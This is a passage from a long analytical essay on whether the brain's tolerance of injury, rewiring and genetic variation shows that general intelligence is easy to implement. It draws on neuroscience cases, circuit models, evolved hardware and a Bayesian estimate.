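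*Is this for real?* (2016), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, pointed out two errors in headlines about a normal man with most of his brain missing. The man's IQ was 75, and about 95% of people score higher. Fluid had also squeezed his brain rather than removed it. Expatica's *Tiny brain, normal life* (2007) quotes Feuillet as saying that the tissue was "completely crushed against the sides of the skull", although he called the brain virtually absent in the same interview. Feuillet told New Scientist that the brain looked 50 to 75% smaller than normal, but that his team had not used software to measure its volume. Squeezed tissue can keep many of its neurons and connections, so the scans don't show how many the man had lost.

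The case is still useful evidence for premise 1. IQ tests measure differences between people, which are small compared with the difference between any person and a machine that can do only one thing. A machine that could learn a language, hold an office job and help bring up two children would have general intelligence even if its IQ were 75. But the case mainly shows that a brain can tolerate a distorted shape, and this brain had decades to adjust.

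### Small injuries with severe effects

Much smaller injuries can do more harm. A stroke that kills 50 cubic centimetres of an adult's left hemisphere, about 4% of the brain, can cause lasting aphasia, a loss of the ability to speak or understand speech. Adults usually do not regain full language after severe damage to the left hemisphere, but the babies studied by Newport and colleagues learned language normally after comparable strokes.

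In 1953 a surgeon removed most of the hippocampus on both sides of the brain, along with some surrounding tissue, from a 27-year-old man with epilepsy known as H.M. *Loss of Recent Memory after Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) reports that he afterwards had an IQ of 112 but could not form lasting memories of new events. He repeatedly reread the same magazines without finding them familiar. H.M. lived for 55 years after the surgery and never regained the ability to form such memories.

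Unlike Lashley's rats, which lost a habit but could learn it again, H.M. kept most of what he knew but could no longer add to it. He could still acquire some skills through practice, such as tracing a star while watching his hand in a mirror, so the operation had destroyed one of the brain systems he used for learning and spared others. No other part of his brain took over the lost function.

Damage to the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord, can be even more disabling. *A human brain network derived from coma-causing brainstem lesions* (Fischer, Boes and colleagues, 2016) compared 12 lesions that had caused coma with 24 that had not. The coma-causing lesions tended to include one small region in the upper part of the pons, the middle section of the brainstem. This region helps to keep the rest of the brain awake. Just as cutting a computer's power cable stops the computer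 even if its software is robust, damage to this region can cause coma even if thinking is not delicate, so we can infer little from the region's importance about how delicate thinking is.

### What predicts recovery

Age is the most familiar predictor of outcome, and the contrast between babies and adults with left-sided strokes supports it, but younger patients don't always do better. In Pulsifer and colleagues' full group of 71, the patients with cortical dysplasia had surgery at 4.6 years on average, about half the age of those with Rasmussen's encephalitis, and ended up with IQs about 36 points lower. The dysplasia patients' seizures had usually begun in the first year of life, and the malformation may have affected the other hemisphere too. Among Kliemann and colleagues' six patients, the one who had surgery latest, at 11, had the highest verbal score, and the one who had it at three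 months had the lowest.

Longer delays before surgery also mean more seizures. *Peri-Insular Hemispherotomy* cites a study of 25 children under three in which the time from first seizure to surgery was the only modifiable predictor of a worse cognitive outcome. So an early operation can help by stopping the seizures sooner, even if a younger brain is no better at relearning.

Some adults also do well. *Resting-State Brain-Networks After Near-Complete Hemispherectomy in Adulthood* (Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues, 2022) describes a high-functioning middle-aged man six years after surgeons disconnected one of his hemispheres because of a massive stroke. His remaining hemisphere had unusually strong links between networks, as in Kliemann and colleagues' patients. This is a single case, and doctors are more likely to publish a surprising recovery than an ordinary poor one.

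Whether an injury affects one side of the brain or both often matters more than its size. *Residual fMRI sensitivity for identity changes in acquired prosopagnosia* describes a 24-year-old woman who had lost the hippocampus and a neighbouring structure on the right side only. She had trouble recognising faces and remembering what she saw, but her general mental functioning was intact and she was attending university, where she used verbal strategies to study. H.M., who had a similar operation on both sides, could not have attended university. *Category-selective deficits are the exception and not the rule*, a study of 64 patients with damage to the areas that recognise words, faces and objects, argues that damage to one half of a two-sided system never impairs it as much as the same amount of damage spread over both halves. The healthy half can compensate and is unaffected by the abnormal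 activity around the lesion.

The depth of the damage also matters. The cortex is large, and its neighbouring or mirror-image areas do similar work, but a small cluster of cells in the brainstem may have no substitute.

People cope better with gradual brain damage than with sudden damage. Desmurget, Bonnetblanc and Duffau (2007), in *Contrasting acute and slow-growing lesions*, observed that a slow-growing tumour can invade an area important for language or movement and cause few obvious problems, while a stroke in the same place is often disabling. This suggests that the brain learns to work around each small loss before the next one. If patients recovered only because other tissue could already perform the lost function, the speed of the damage should make little difference. But the comparison isn't exact, because a tumour can leave working neurons inside it, while a stroke kills nearly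 all the neurons in the area it damages.

### Spare capacity and relearning

An ability can survive a brain injury because the remaining tissue could already support it, which is spare capacity, or because the person relearned it with that tissue. Only relearning is direct evidence about the learning machinery. Spare capacity alone could explain why IQs were nearly the same before and after hemispherectomy, but people who had strokes at birth must have learned language with the remaining tissue, because they had none before the injury.

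Makin and Krakauer's argument makes this distinction less clear. They note that the right hemisphere helps with language in healthy people, and that some people without brain damage process language mainly on the right. In their view, recovery strengthens abilities that a brain area already has in a weak or hidden form.

In one experiment, mice had spare capacity in the cortex but needed experience to use it. Researchers destroyed the patch of cortex devoted to one whisker. Some neurons in neighbouring patches had already responded weakly to that whisker. They began to respond more strongly, but only after the researchers plucked the other whiskers, forcing the mice to rely on the remaining one. No new neurons switched to that whisker.

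The same may be true of a baby's right hemisphere. Even if it is ready to learn language from birth, it still has to learn every word and grammatical rule. The stroke patients therefore show that the brain can lose much of its learning machinery and still learn a language. This partly supports premise 2, although a healthy hemisphere is a nearly complete second copy of the machinery rather than a damaged one.

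Both hemispheres grow from the same genes and use the same learning rules, so losing one is like building an artificial network at half the intended size, which is a mistake in a single hyperparameter. A poor learning rule, like the wrong blueprint for von Neumann's units, would affect every part of the network. Cortical dysplasia is closer to this second kind of mistake because the machinery itself develops abnormally. In Pulsifer and colleagues' study, patients with dysplasia had by far the lowest IQs, but early seizures may account for much of the difference, so we can't tell from this comparison how far the machinery can vary before it stops working.

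## Developmental and genetic variation: does the learning machinery tolerate change?

An adult's tolerance of lost synapses hardly tests premise 2, because most of the learning happened before the loss. Similarly, deleting a hundred of a trained artificial network's million weights will probably change its output very little, but this doesn't show that the network would have learned anything with training steps ten times larger.

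A better test of premise 2 is to change the machinery before learning starts and see whether the brain still learns. An inherited mutation is present in every cell from conception, so it can alter a learning rule or a wiring plan throughout the brain, much as a hyperparameter affects a whole network. Surgery on a newborn animal can redirect its wiring before the animal has used it. Animal experiments also avoid some of the confounds in medical cases such as cortical dysplasia, where seizures accompany the abnormal machinery.

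### Ferrets that see with the auditory cortex

Signals from the eyes and ears pass through the thalamus, deep in the brain, on their way to the cortex. One part of the thalamus sends visual signals to the visual cortex, and another sends auditory signals to the auditory cortex. Much of this wiring is still growing when a ferret is born, which allowed Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT to redirect it.

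The researchers operated on newborn ferrets, destroying the fibres that carry sound signals to the auditory thalamus and some of the tissue where fibres from the eye normally end. Fibres from the eye then grew into the auditory thalamus, which relayed visual signals to the auditory cortex. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* reviews the earlier work on newborn hamsters that led to this technique.

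To find out what the ferrets experienced, the researchers rewired only one side of the brain. They trained the animals to go left when a light appeared on the normal side and right when they heard a sound (Mind Hacks, *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard*, 2006). Then they showed a light to the rewired side. If the ferrets had experienced the light as a sound, they should have gone right. They went left.

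The ferrets were using their rewired auditory cortex to detect the light. Makin and Krakauer describe a further check in which the researchers destroyed the usual visual pathway through the thalamus, and the ferrets still detected the light. When the researchers also destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets mostly failed to detect the light, although they still responded to sounds.

The rewired cortex did not process vision as well as normal visual cortex, MIT News reported at the time in *MIT researcher finds that part of brain used for hearing can learn to 'see'*. The ferrets could make out striped patterns, but not ones as fine as a normal ferret can. *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) found similarly mixed results in the neurons.

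In a normal visual cortex, each neuron responds best to edges at a particular angle, and neurons with similar preferences sit together in an orderly map. The rewired auditory cortex developed such a map too, and its neurons were just as selective. But the map was cruder, with 1.1 pinwheels (points where regions preferring different angles meet) per square millimetre, compared with 4.5 in the visual cortex. The Pallas Lab, run by one of the researchers on the behavioural study, later found that the rewired cortex processed sound less well.

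Makin and Krakauer doubt that the auditory cortex acquired a new function. They argue that the behavioural test required the ferrets only to detect a signal, which any sensory cortex might manage, and didn't show that they used their new map of angles. But another group rewired hamsters in a similar way and later removed most or all of their visual cortex. Some of these animals still learned to distinguish striped patterns, which seems to require somewhat more than detection.

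The dispute matters more for theories of how the brain recovers than for premise 2. If all sensory cortex performs much the same operations, as the ferret researchers suggested, those operations still work on signals that the auditory cortex did not evolve to process.

However, the surgery mainly changed the data that the auditory cortex received, and did not directly alter its cell types or learning rules. The change was similar to training a speech-recognition network on pictures. The surgery also left some old connections in place, and these affected what the animals learned. *Patterning and Plasticity of the Cerebral Cortex* (Sur and Rubenstein, 2005) describes rewired mice that learned to fear a light about as fast as normal mice learn to fear a sound, and much faster than normal mice learn to fear a light. The auditory thalamus connects directly to the amygdala, a region involved in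 fear, so signals from the light could now take that direct route.

### Mice without cortical layers

The neocortex normally has six layers, each with its own mix of cell types, and many neuroscientists think each layer performs one step of a calculation. Reeler mice have a mutation that disrupts this structure because it stops them from making reelin, a protein that guides newborn neurons to their places. *The Functioning of a Cortex without Layers* (Guy and Staiger, 2017) shows that neurons that would normally sit in different layers are mixed together at every depth.

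Reeler mice still learn. In a maze with eight arms, they began worse than normal mice, but training removed the difference. In another experiment, they learned as quickly as normal mice to swim to a submerged platform marked by a striped pattern, and they remembered this months later. Their depth perception and sharpness of vision were also normal, although at least one study found them worse at distinguishing the angles of stripes. *The disorganized visual cortex in reelin-deficient mice is functional and allows for enhanced plasticity* (Pielecka-Fortuna, Wagener and colleagues, 2014) reports more plasticity, or lasting change in response to experience, than in normal mice.

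Guy and Staiger conclude that layers as such have no function in processing information. They point out that birds have no layered neocortex, yet some make tools and plan ahead.

However, reeler mice stagger because the cerebellum, which coordinates movement, is shrunken, and many die within weeks of birth because they feed poorly after weaning. The behavioural tests therefore cover only the survivors. People who lack reelin do much worse than the mice. Their cortex has abnormally few folds, and they usually have severe intellectual disability. Reelin also affects how synapses work in adults, so it is hard to tell how much of the harm comes from the missing layers.

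The larger problem for Ngo is that the mutation mostly changes where neurons sit. A reeler cortex has all the usual cell types, about the usual number of neurons and a normal ratio of excitatory to inhibitory cells. Incoming fibres take strange routes but still connect to the right cells. Position matters in a brain because longer fibres take up space and delay signals. Guy and Staiger calculate that each extra millimetre of fibre delays a signal by about 0.77 milliseconds. In software, a unit has no physical position that affects the result. An engineer does have to choose which units connect to which, but reeler mice still have nearly normal connections.

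The mutation did weaken the signals from the thalamus to the cortex. The cortex made up for this with stronger excitation among its own neurons, weaker inhibition, or both. This is better evidence for premise 2, because artificial networks also have a setting for the strength of an input. But here too, the brain corrected a bad value rather than simply working with it.

### Twenty million versions of one circuit

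The settings can be tested more systematically in small circuits. *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (Prinz, Bucher and Marder, 2004) modelled a circuit that drives rhythmic movements of the lobster's stomach. Three types of neuron fire in turn, and the order and timing of their bursts are easy to measure.

The model had three neurons, one for each type, and seven synapses. The researchers picked five versions of two of the neurons and six versions of the third. They gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, from zero to strong enough to overwhelm the receiving neuron, and simulated all 5⁶ × 6⁴ = 20,250,000 combinations. About 20% of the circuits fired in the right order. For a stricter test, they took 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst, from recordings of 99 lobsters. In 452,516 circuits, or 2.2%, every feature fell within two standard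 deviations of its average across the lobsters.

These circuits differed greatly from one another. All 150 combinations of neurons could produce the rhythm with suitable synapses, and six of the seven synapses could have any strength in the tested range. The seventh was almost always weak, exceeding 3% of the maximum strength in only one working circuit in a thousand. Prinz and colleagues showed two circuits with very similar rhythms even though every setting they compared differed at least threefold.

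This is a clear case of degeneracy, because different parts and settings produce the same rhythm. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) found the same in a simpler model of this circuit, where seven of 15 settings spanned more than 94% of their allowed range even though the rhythms were similar.

Each setting can still matter in a degenerate circuit. Suppose a circuit has two settings, *x* and *y*, each ranging from 0 to 10, and works when their sum is between 9 and 11. Any value of either setting can work with some value of the other, but only 19% of all pairs work, and fixing *x* limits *y* to a range of at most 2 units. Prinz and colleagues similarly concluded that the rhythm depends on how the settings match one another.

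Such matching helps a designer who can see the result of each adjustment, because changing one setting can make up for a poor choice of another. Even random guessing would find one of the 2.2% after about 45 attempts on average.

But Prinz and colleagues started with good neurons, chosen from almost 1.7 million models. Only nine of the models, about one in 190,000, met all their requirements for the pacemaker, the neuron that sets the rhythm. The requirements were probably stricter than necessary, but picking neurons at random would still have taken far more than 45 attempts. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) supports this concern, finding that in the same kind of circuit, changes in the neurons' own electrical properties did more harm than changes in the synapses between them.

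In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned whether a database of simulated circuits can show how much real ones vary. A circuit may also work in ordinary conditions but fail in others. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* (2022) points out that disturbances can reveal differences between circuits that seemed identical. Prinz and colleagues acknowledged that many of their circuits might fail if they also had to respond properly to the chemicals that alter the rhythm in a living lobster.

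Real lobsters probably don't find their settings by chance. *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions* (Grashow, Brookings and Marder, 2010) describes evidence that neurons tune themselves towards a target level of activity. The simulated circuits perform a fixed function and don't learn, so they are only indirect evidence about the settings that learning requires.

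### Broken genes and missing chemicals

Genetic disorders provide the clearest evidence that human learning machinery can fail. The *Intellectual Disability / Developmental Delay Panel with Genome Wide CNV Analysis*, a genetic test from the Dutch hospital Radboudumc, covers 2,039 genes, about a tenth of all human protein-coding genes. Not every gene it covers is a proven cause, but geneticists have firmly linked well over a thousand genes to these disorders.

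Intelligence is less delicate than the number suggests. Under its *Curation criteria*, the SysNDD database includes conditions that range from severe intellectual disability to learning difficulties, as well as disorders that impair cognition in only about 10% of the people who have them. Many of the genes do general work that every cell needs but a computer program does not, such as producing energy or clearing waste.

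Phenylketonuria shows that the developing brain tolerates a large but limited error in one part of its chemistry. A child with this disorder inherits two faulty copies of the gene for a liver enzyme that breaks down phenylalanine, a component of most proteins in food. In the classic form, phenylalanine in the blood rises to 20 or more times its normal level, and most untreated children develop severe intellectual disability. A special diet, started soon after birth, prevents most of the harm. Doctors generally leave children untreated if the level stays below about six times normal.

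Iodine deficiency can be just as damaging. The body needs iodine to make thyroid hormone, which controls much of the brain's development. A severe shortage during pregnancy can cause intellectual disability and deafness that iodine given in later childhood can't reverse. But the amount doesn't have to be exact. A fraction of a milligram a day prevents this damage, and most people can take in several times the minimum without harm.

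Losing a gene completely is like deleting a line from a program. If the program crashes, the line was necessary, but the crash doesn't show how precise the numbers in that line had to be. Changes in a gene's dose are more informative about precision.

People have two copies of most genes, and someone with one broken copy often makes about half the usual amount of the protein. For many genes, half is enough. Parents of children with phenylketonuria usually have one broken copy each and are healthy, as are carriers of the many other disorders that appear only when both copies fail.

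The brain tolerates much less change in some other genes. One is *MECP2*, which regulates the activity of many genes in neurons. Girls with one faulty copy usually develop Rett syndrome, in which they lose speech and the purposeful use of their hands in early childhood. Boys normally have a single copy, and a second one, which doubles the dose, usually causes severe intellectual disability.

Sur and Rubenstein describe two genes that help to lay out the cortex in mouse embryos. Slightly more or less *Emx2* activity makes some areas of the cortex larger and others smaller, and gradual responses like this make tuning easy. Moderately reducing *Fgf8* activity decreases cell death along the front midline of the developing brain, but removing nearly all of it increases cell death. A designer would find *Fgf8* harder to adjust by trial and error, because the effect of a small change could be the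 opposite of a large one's.

### Small differences between people

Few differences in cognitive ability come from a single broken gene. Studies of up to three million people have linked thousands of common genetic variants to cognitive ability or years of schooling. A typical variant is associated with only a week or two of extra schooling, and some of that may reflect family circumstances.

Any two unrelated people differ in many of these variants, yet nearly everyone learns to talk and reason. This supports premise 2, since at least some of the variants must affect the learning machinery. But natural selection has already filtered them. People with a variant that severely damages learning tend to have fewer children, which keeps the variant rare. Studying only common variants can therefore make the learning machinery seem more tolerant of change than it is.

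Some people also expect that an AI at the bottom of the human range will soon pass the top, because human brains are so alike. Katja Grace rejected this inference in a 2015 essay for AI Impacts, arguing that the most able people may have the same brain design as everyone else but a copy that works better.

Grace compared people to a yard of rocket cars that look alike but have very different top speeds. One of them barely moves because its fuel tank is broken. If someone's first home-made car moves at the same speed, that doesn't show it will soon catch up with the other rocket cars. The broken rocket car can be repaired in an afternoon because nearly all of its design work is done, while the home-made car may need two centuries of development.

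Harmful mutations would produce a range of human ability however hard it is to improve the brain's design. Suppose that in each generation, mutation breaks a fraction *μ* of the working copies of a gene, and that each broken copy reduces the number of children a person has by a fraction *s*. If *q* is the fraction of copies that are broken, selection removes about *sq* of all copies per generation. The two processes balance when

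*q* = *μ*/*s*.

If the mutation rate *μ* is one in 100,000 and the selection coefficient *s* is one in 100, about one gene copy in 1,000 will be broken at any time. Over thousands of genes, this adds up to a lasting spread of ability. The formula does not include the difficulty of designing a better brain, so we can't infer that difficulty from the spread alone.

Grace allowed that human variation could still be informative if the harm from a typical mutation is closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly more intelligent person, or if variation has causes other than harmful mutations. The discovery of so many common variants makes the second possibility more plausible, because a variant with a tiny effect could be a harmless adjustment rather than a defect. Even so, all these variants adjust a brain that already works.

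Grace's argument also limits what Ngo can infer from genetic tolerance. A person with a damaged gene still has thousands of others that evolution has adjusted to work together. An engineer's early prototype may have no more faults than that person's brain and still lack something that every human brain has. Mild impairment in people is therefore weak evidence about how a machine with an incomplete design will perform.

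### The reader's three candidates

The reader who commented on *How hard is implementing intelligence?* thought the balance of excitation and inhibition, the many transmitters and receptors, and the timing of critical periods might all be crucial. The evidence is strongest for the first. Most people with Dravet syndrome, a severe form of epilepsy, have one broken copy of *SCN1A*, the gene for a sodium channel that many inhibitory neurons need to fire rapidly. The other copy works, but inhibition is still too weak. Seizures begin in the first year of life, development usually slows in the second, and most patients have an intellectual disability. The seizures may cause some of the harm, but they too result from the faulty channel.

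In Prinz and colleagues' model neurons, the density of sodium channels varied fivefold without preventing a normal rhythm, probably because other settings in those circuits happened to compensate. In Dravet syndrome, by contrast, a whole class of neurons has half the normal supply of one sodium channel, and the brain's own regulators can't fully correct the shortage. The balance between excitation and inhibition can evidently vary within limits, as it does when people drink alcohol, but a shortage this large can push it beyond them.

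The evidence on transmitters and receptors is more mixed. The protein SynGAP limits the strengthening of excitatory synapses, so it is part of the brain's learning rule. People with only one working copy of its gene usually have an intellectual disability. This is probably the most direct evidence against premise 2, since their brains are still whole and most of the other machinery is normal. But many other genes that affect signalling between neurons cause no obvious problems when only one copy works.

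Critical periods depend partly on the same balance. According to Sur and Rubenstein, inhibition in the visual cortex must reach a certain level to start and end the period when experience can change how strongly each eye drives the cortex. Even subtle changes in inhibition can alter the resulting connections. If an experimenter closes one of a young animal's eyes during this critical period, neurons in the visual cortex come to respond almost entirely to the other eye.

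Poor vision in one eye doesn't lower general intelligence, but language, like vision, has a sensitive period. Deaf people who first encounter a full language, spoken or signed, after early childhood often never fully master its grammar. This period lasts for years, so its timing doesn't need to be precise, but an engineer who let a system's learning slow down too early might get a similar deficit.

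The brain therefore tolerates changes in where its neurons sit and which sense supplies their input. It also tolerates large differences in many individual connection strengths if other settings compensate. It is much less tolerant of changes in overall inhibition and in the amounts of certain proteins. A robust brain can still have crucial settings, and for some of them a twofold error is too large.

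A twofold error is still large by an engineer's standards. Someone who changed a setting by 40% at a time could search a thousandfold range in about 20 steps. But this works only if the rest of the system is good enough for the right value to make a visible difference, and in every case from ferrets to Dravet syndrome, evolution had already supplied the rest.

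## Does a tolerant system mean an easy design?

An engineer starts without evolution's help, so the tolerance argument also needs premise 3, that a system which tolerates biological disturbance also tolerates a designer's mistakes. Whether premise 3 is true depends on how many of the designs an engineer might try would work and how much the engineer can learn from the ones that fail.

### The fraction of designs that work

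Let *p* be the fraction of the designs an engineer might reasonably try that work. To pick out a working design, the engineer has to supply about −log₂(*p*) bits of information. Each bit halves the number of candidates, so if one in eight works, the engineer needs three bits. Of the simulated lobster circuits, 2.2% worked, so picking out a working one would take about 5.5 bits.

The value of *p* depends partly on what the engineer already knows. A better theory of how brains learn would rule out many bad candidates and so raise *p*, without changing how tolerant brains are.

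Suppose a design has ten settings. If each one works across half of its plausible range, *p* is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1,024, and the engineer needs 10 bits. If each works across only a tenth of its range, *p* is 10⁻¹⁰ and the engineer needs about 33 bits. Someone who guesses all ten settings at once, and learns only whether the whole design works, will need 1,024 attempts on average in the first case and ten billion in the second. At one attempt a day, those would take just under three years and about 27 million years.

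If the engineer can test the settings one at a time, the average falls to 10 × 2 = 20 attempts for wide ranges and 10 × 10 = 100 for narrow ones. In this example, feedback on partial success matters more than tolerance, since narrow ranges with feedback take 100 attempts and wide ranges without it take 1,024.

Feedback on individual settings helps because an engineer learns almost nothing from an unsurprising result. If a design has one chance in ten billion of working, testing the whole design yields about 3.5 billionths of a bit of information on average. Testing one setting that has a one-in-ten chance of being right yields nearly half a bit.

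In real systems, settings often matter in combination. Suppose an improvement becomes visible only when *k* settings are right together, and each setting works in a fraction *r* of its range. Finding all ten then takes (10/*k*) × (1/*r*)ᵏ attempts on average:

| Settings that must be right together | Attempts if each works in half its range | Attempts if each works in a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 100 |
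| 2 | 20 | 500 |
| 5 | 64 | 200,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10,000,000,000 |

The brain's tolerance shows how much its design can change before it fails. This puts a lower limit on *p*, because all the designs close to the brain's also work, but the limit can be tiny. If the learning machinery has 100 settings, and each can vary independently over half its range, the working region around the brain's design is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the design space, or about 10⁻³⁰. The brain's design could therefore tolerate a large change in every setting and still be nearly impossible to find by guessing. Other working designs may exist far from the brain's, but its tolerance is no evidence of how many.

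### A circuit that evolved on a chip

Good feedback can lead to a very rare design quickly, even if that design is delicate. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Adrian Thompson (1996) used artificial evolution to design a circuit for telling a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone. The circuit was built on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose wiring can be changed by software. A string of 1,800 bits determined what each of 100 cells on the chip did and which neighbours it took signals from. An engineer would normally time the signal with a clock, but Thompson did not provide one, and each cell reacts in less than five billionths of a second, far too fast to time either tone by itself.

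A program generated 50 random strings, loaded each onto the real chip and scored the resulting circuit. It then bred a new generation, giving higher-scoring strings more offspring and making a few random changes. None of the original 50 circuits could do the task at all, and the best produced a constant five volts whatever the input. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit switched cleanly between zero and five volts as the tone changed. The run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks, during which Thompson worked on something else. It tested about 250,000 of the roughly 10⁵⁴² possible strings.

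This was possible because Thompson scored each circuit on the difference between its average output for the two tones, so a slightly better circuit got a slightly higher score. Earlier attempts, which checked only whether the output voltage was high enough to count as a digital 1, had failed. The graded score also needed two correction factors. Without them, useless circuits that passed the input straight to the output would have scored well enough to trap the population. Designing good feedback can therefore be a substantial part of tuning.

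The finished circuit was much less tolerant than most brains. It worked perfectly over the 10°C range that the laboratory temperature covered during the run. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the windows, the output flickered. When he moved the best circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and it also performed worse on a different chip of the same model.

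Only 32 of the cells mattered. Some of these had no wired path to the output, but the circuit became less reliable when Thompson held them at a constant value. He and a colleague later simulated the circuit's logic and rebuilt it from separate components, but neither version worked. The circuit evidently relied on physical properties of the chip that don't appear in a logic diagram.

Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, found similar behaviour on newer chips. They evolved a circuit that emits pulses at a chosen rate and copied it to three other chips of the same model. It did not work on two and ran at a completely different rate on the third. But a simple oscillator they had designed by hand ran on all four chips they tried, at frequencies within 6% of one another. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern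 FPGA* reports a new tone discriminator, so Thompson's success wasn't peculiar to one model of chip.

Thompson's later circuits were more robust because he changed the conditions in which they evolved. He evolved the final population from the first experiment further on five chips kept at extremes of temperature and supply voltage. Some robustness evolved in four cases out of five. In another experiment under varied conditions, he provided an optional clock signal. The evolved circuit used it, and an ordinary digital simulation reproduced the circuit's behaviour exactly.

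Selection in these experiments made the circuits tolerant of the disturbances they were exposed to, but not very tolerant of others. Brains were exposed to disturbances such as knocks, fevers, infections and poor diets.

### Why evolution tends to produce robust brains

Brains also faced mutations, which are more like a designer's mistakes because they change the design itself. *Evolving Fault Tolerant Systems* (Thompson, 1995) uses a toy model to show how evolution can favour designs that tolerate mutations. Each design was a string of five bits. The string 00000 scored 10, but every other string within three changes of it scored zero. The string 11111 scored 9, and the five strings one change away from it scored 5. Thompson started a population of 30 at 00000 and let it reproduce for 200 generations, with an average of one random change per string. In nearly every run, the population left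 00000 and settled around 11111.

This happens because most offspring differ from their parents. If each bit has a one-in-five chance of flipping, only a third of the offspring are exact copies. At that rate, the offspring of 00000 score 3.3 on average, while those of 11111 score 5.0. The effect was much weaker when Thompson used larger, randomly generated problems, where a mutation did 5% less damage to an evolved design than to an equally good design that had not evolved.

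Conrad Waddington, a British biologist, argued in the 1940s that natural selection also builds buffers into development, so that an embryo tends to reach the same final form despite differences in its genes and surroundings. He called this tendency canalisation. Waddington later heated fruit-fly pupae and found that some grew wings without one of the usual veins. He bred from these flies for many generations, and eventually some of their descendants lacked the vein without being heated. The original flies must have carried genetic differences that affected the vein, but normal development had hidden them.

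Blind search also tends to find robust designs first because more genetic variants produce them, an effect the evolutionary biologist Andreas Wagner has emphasised. Suppose that 100 algorithms could produce general intelligence. For 99 of them, one variant in a billion works, and for the last, one in a million does. A search that tries variants of all 100 equally often will find the robust algorithm first about 91% of the time, even though 99% of the algorithms are delicate.

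If the brain is robust because many variants of its algorithm work, as Wagner's account suggests, an engineer who copies the algorithm will also have many working variants to find. If it is robust because buffers compensate for disturbances, as in Waddington's account, the underlying algorithm may be delicate, and the engineer may need to copy the buffers as well. An engineer who uses a different algorithm can't count on it having many working variants or similar buffers.

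### How much a robust brain should change an estimate

Evidence supports a hypothesis only to the extent that it is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The ratio of these two probabilities is the likelihood ratio, and it multiplies the odds:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(robust brain | easy) / P(robust brain | hard)

Suppose someone initially thinks that general intelligence is equally likely to be easy or hard to implement, and that the probability of a robust brain is 0.95 if it is easy. If evolution would probably have made the brain robust anyway, the probability of a robust brain if implementation is hard might be 0.8. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95/0.8, or about 1.2, and observing a robust brain raises the probability that implementation is easy from 50% to only 54%. If evolution can rarely make a delicate kind of intelligence robust, the 0.8 might instead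 be 0.3. The ratio is then about 3.2, and the probability that implementation is easy rises to 76%.

A figure close to 0.8 seems more reasonable than 0.3 for tolerance in general. Every animal brain has to work with noisy cells and an imperfect genome, so one that could not tolerate them would not have survived, however hard its algorithm was to implement.

Some kinds of tolerance are better evidence of an easy design because selection is less likely to have produced them. Surgeons have connected ferrets' eyes to the auditory thalamus, which doesn't happen in the wild, and babies who survived large strokes were probably too rare in the past to have much influence on evolution. If the learning machinery were very sensitive to changes in its inputs or size, these brains should have done much worse. But selection for other kinds of tolerance may have helped them indirectly, since a developmental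 rule that adjusts to normal differences in growth may also adjust to surgical changes.

The genes that cause intellectual disability when one copy fails are evidence in the other direction. These mutations recur in every generation, so evolution has had many chances to buffer the brain against them, but it has not done so for *SYNGAP1*, the gene for SynGAP.

Someone might give the unusual kinds of tolerance a likelihood ratio of 2 and the sensitive genes a ratio of 0.7. Multiplied, these give 1.4, which would raise a probability of 50% to 58%. The ratios are guesses, and multiplying them assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent under each hypothesis. With ratios like these, even impressive examples of tolerance would leave a forecaster fairly close to the starting probability.

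### Robust yet fragile

Tolerance can even make a system harder to design. Jean Carlson, a physicist, and John Doyle, a control theorist, studied systems that are "robust yet fragile", meaning that they tolerate the disturbances they evolved or were built to withstand but can be very sensitive to others. In one of their models, a forester wants to grow as many trees as possible without losing many to fire. The forester puts most of the firebreaks where sparks fall most often, so the forest becomes dense and safe from ordinary fires. But if sparks begin to fall somewhere else, one can burn a huge area.

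In 2002 Doyle and Marie Csete, a physician and biologist, applied this idea to living cells. They argued that much of the complexity of cells and modern aircraft exists to keep them working in uncertain conditions, and that much simpler versions could perform the basic functions in a controlled environment. For example, the gut bacterium *E. coli* has more than 4,000 genes, but only about 300 are individually essential in a rich laboratory broth.

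Unlike Thompson's first circuit, an airliner is tolerant but hard to design. It can lose an engine in a storm and still land, and this requirement is part of the reason thousands of people spend years designing it. Its many sensors, controllers and backups must also work together, and a faulty controller can be more dangerous than the gust it is meant to correct.

Premise 3 therefore fails as a general rule. Thompson's circuit was delicate but easy to tune, and an airliner is robust but hard to design. The premise could still be true of brains, depending partly on whether engineers can leave out the machinery that makes brains robust.

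### What an engineer can leave out

*Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* argues that people building AGI can leave out a great deal. The essay uses Thompson's circuit to warn neuroscientists that the full explanation of how a brain circuit works may be hopelessly complicated. A neuron has dozens of physical properties besides its main inputs and outputs, and evolution may have put any of them to use. But the circuit's useful function can still be simple. Neuroscientists have spent decades studying the few dozen neurons that drive the rhythm of the lobster's stomach and still can't fully explain them, yet a programmer can produce a rhythm with a single line of code.

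The same is true of the tone discriminator. Counting pulses against a clock is a simpler way to distinguish two tones and works on any chip, so nobody with that goal would copy the circuit's unconnected cells.

The essay applies this argument most confidently to the neocortex, which it describes as a fairly uniform machine for learning patterns, predicting and choosing actions. It applies the argument much less confidently to the brainstem and hypothalamus, where an instinct may have evolved simply because it helped in 500 situations and did harm in 499 others. This distinction supports the view of Ngo, who also places abstract thought in the neocortex. But the uniformity of the neocortex is disputed, and an engineer has to know what a circuit does before replacing it with something simpler. A rhythm is easy to recognise in a recording, but the function of a rule that changes synapses may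 become clear only after the whole system has learned something.

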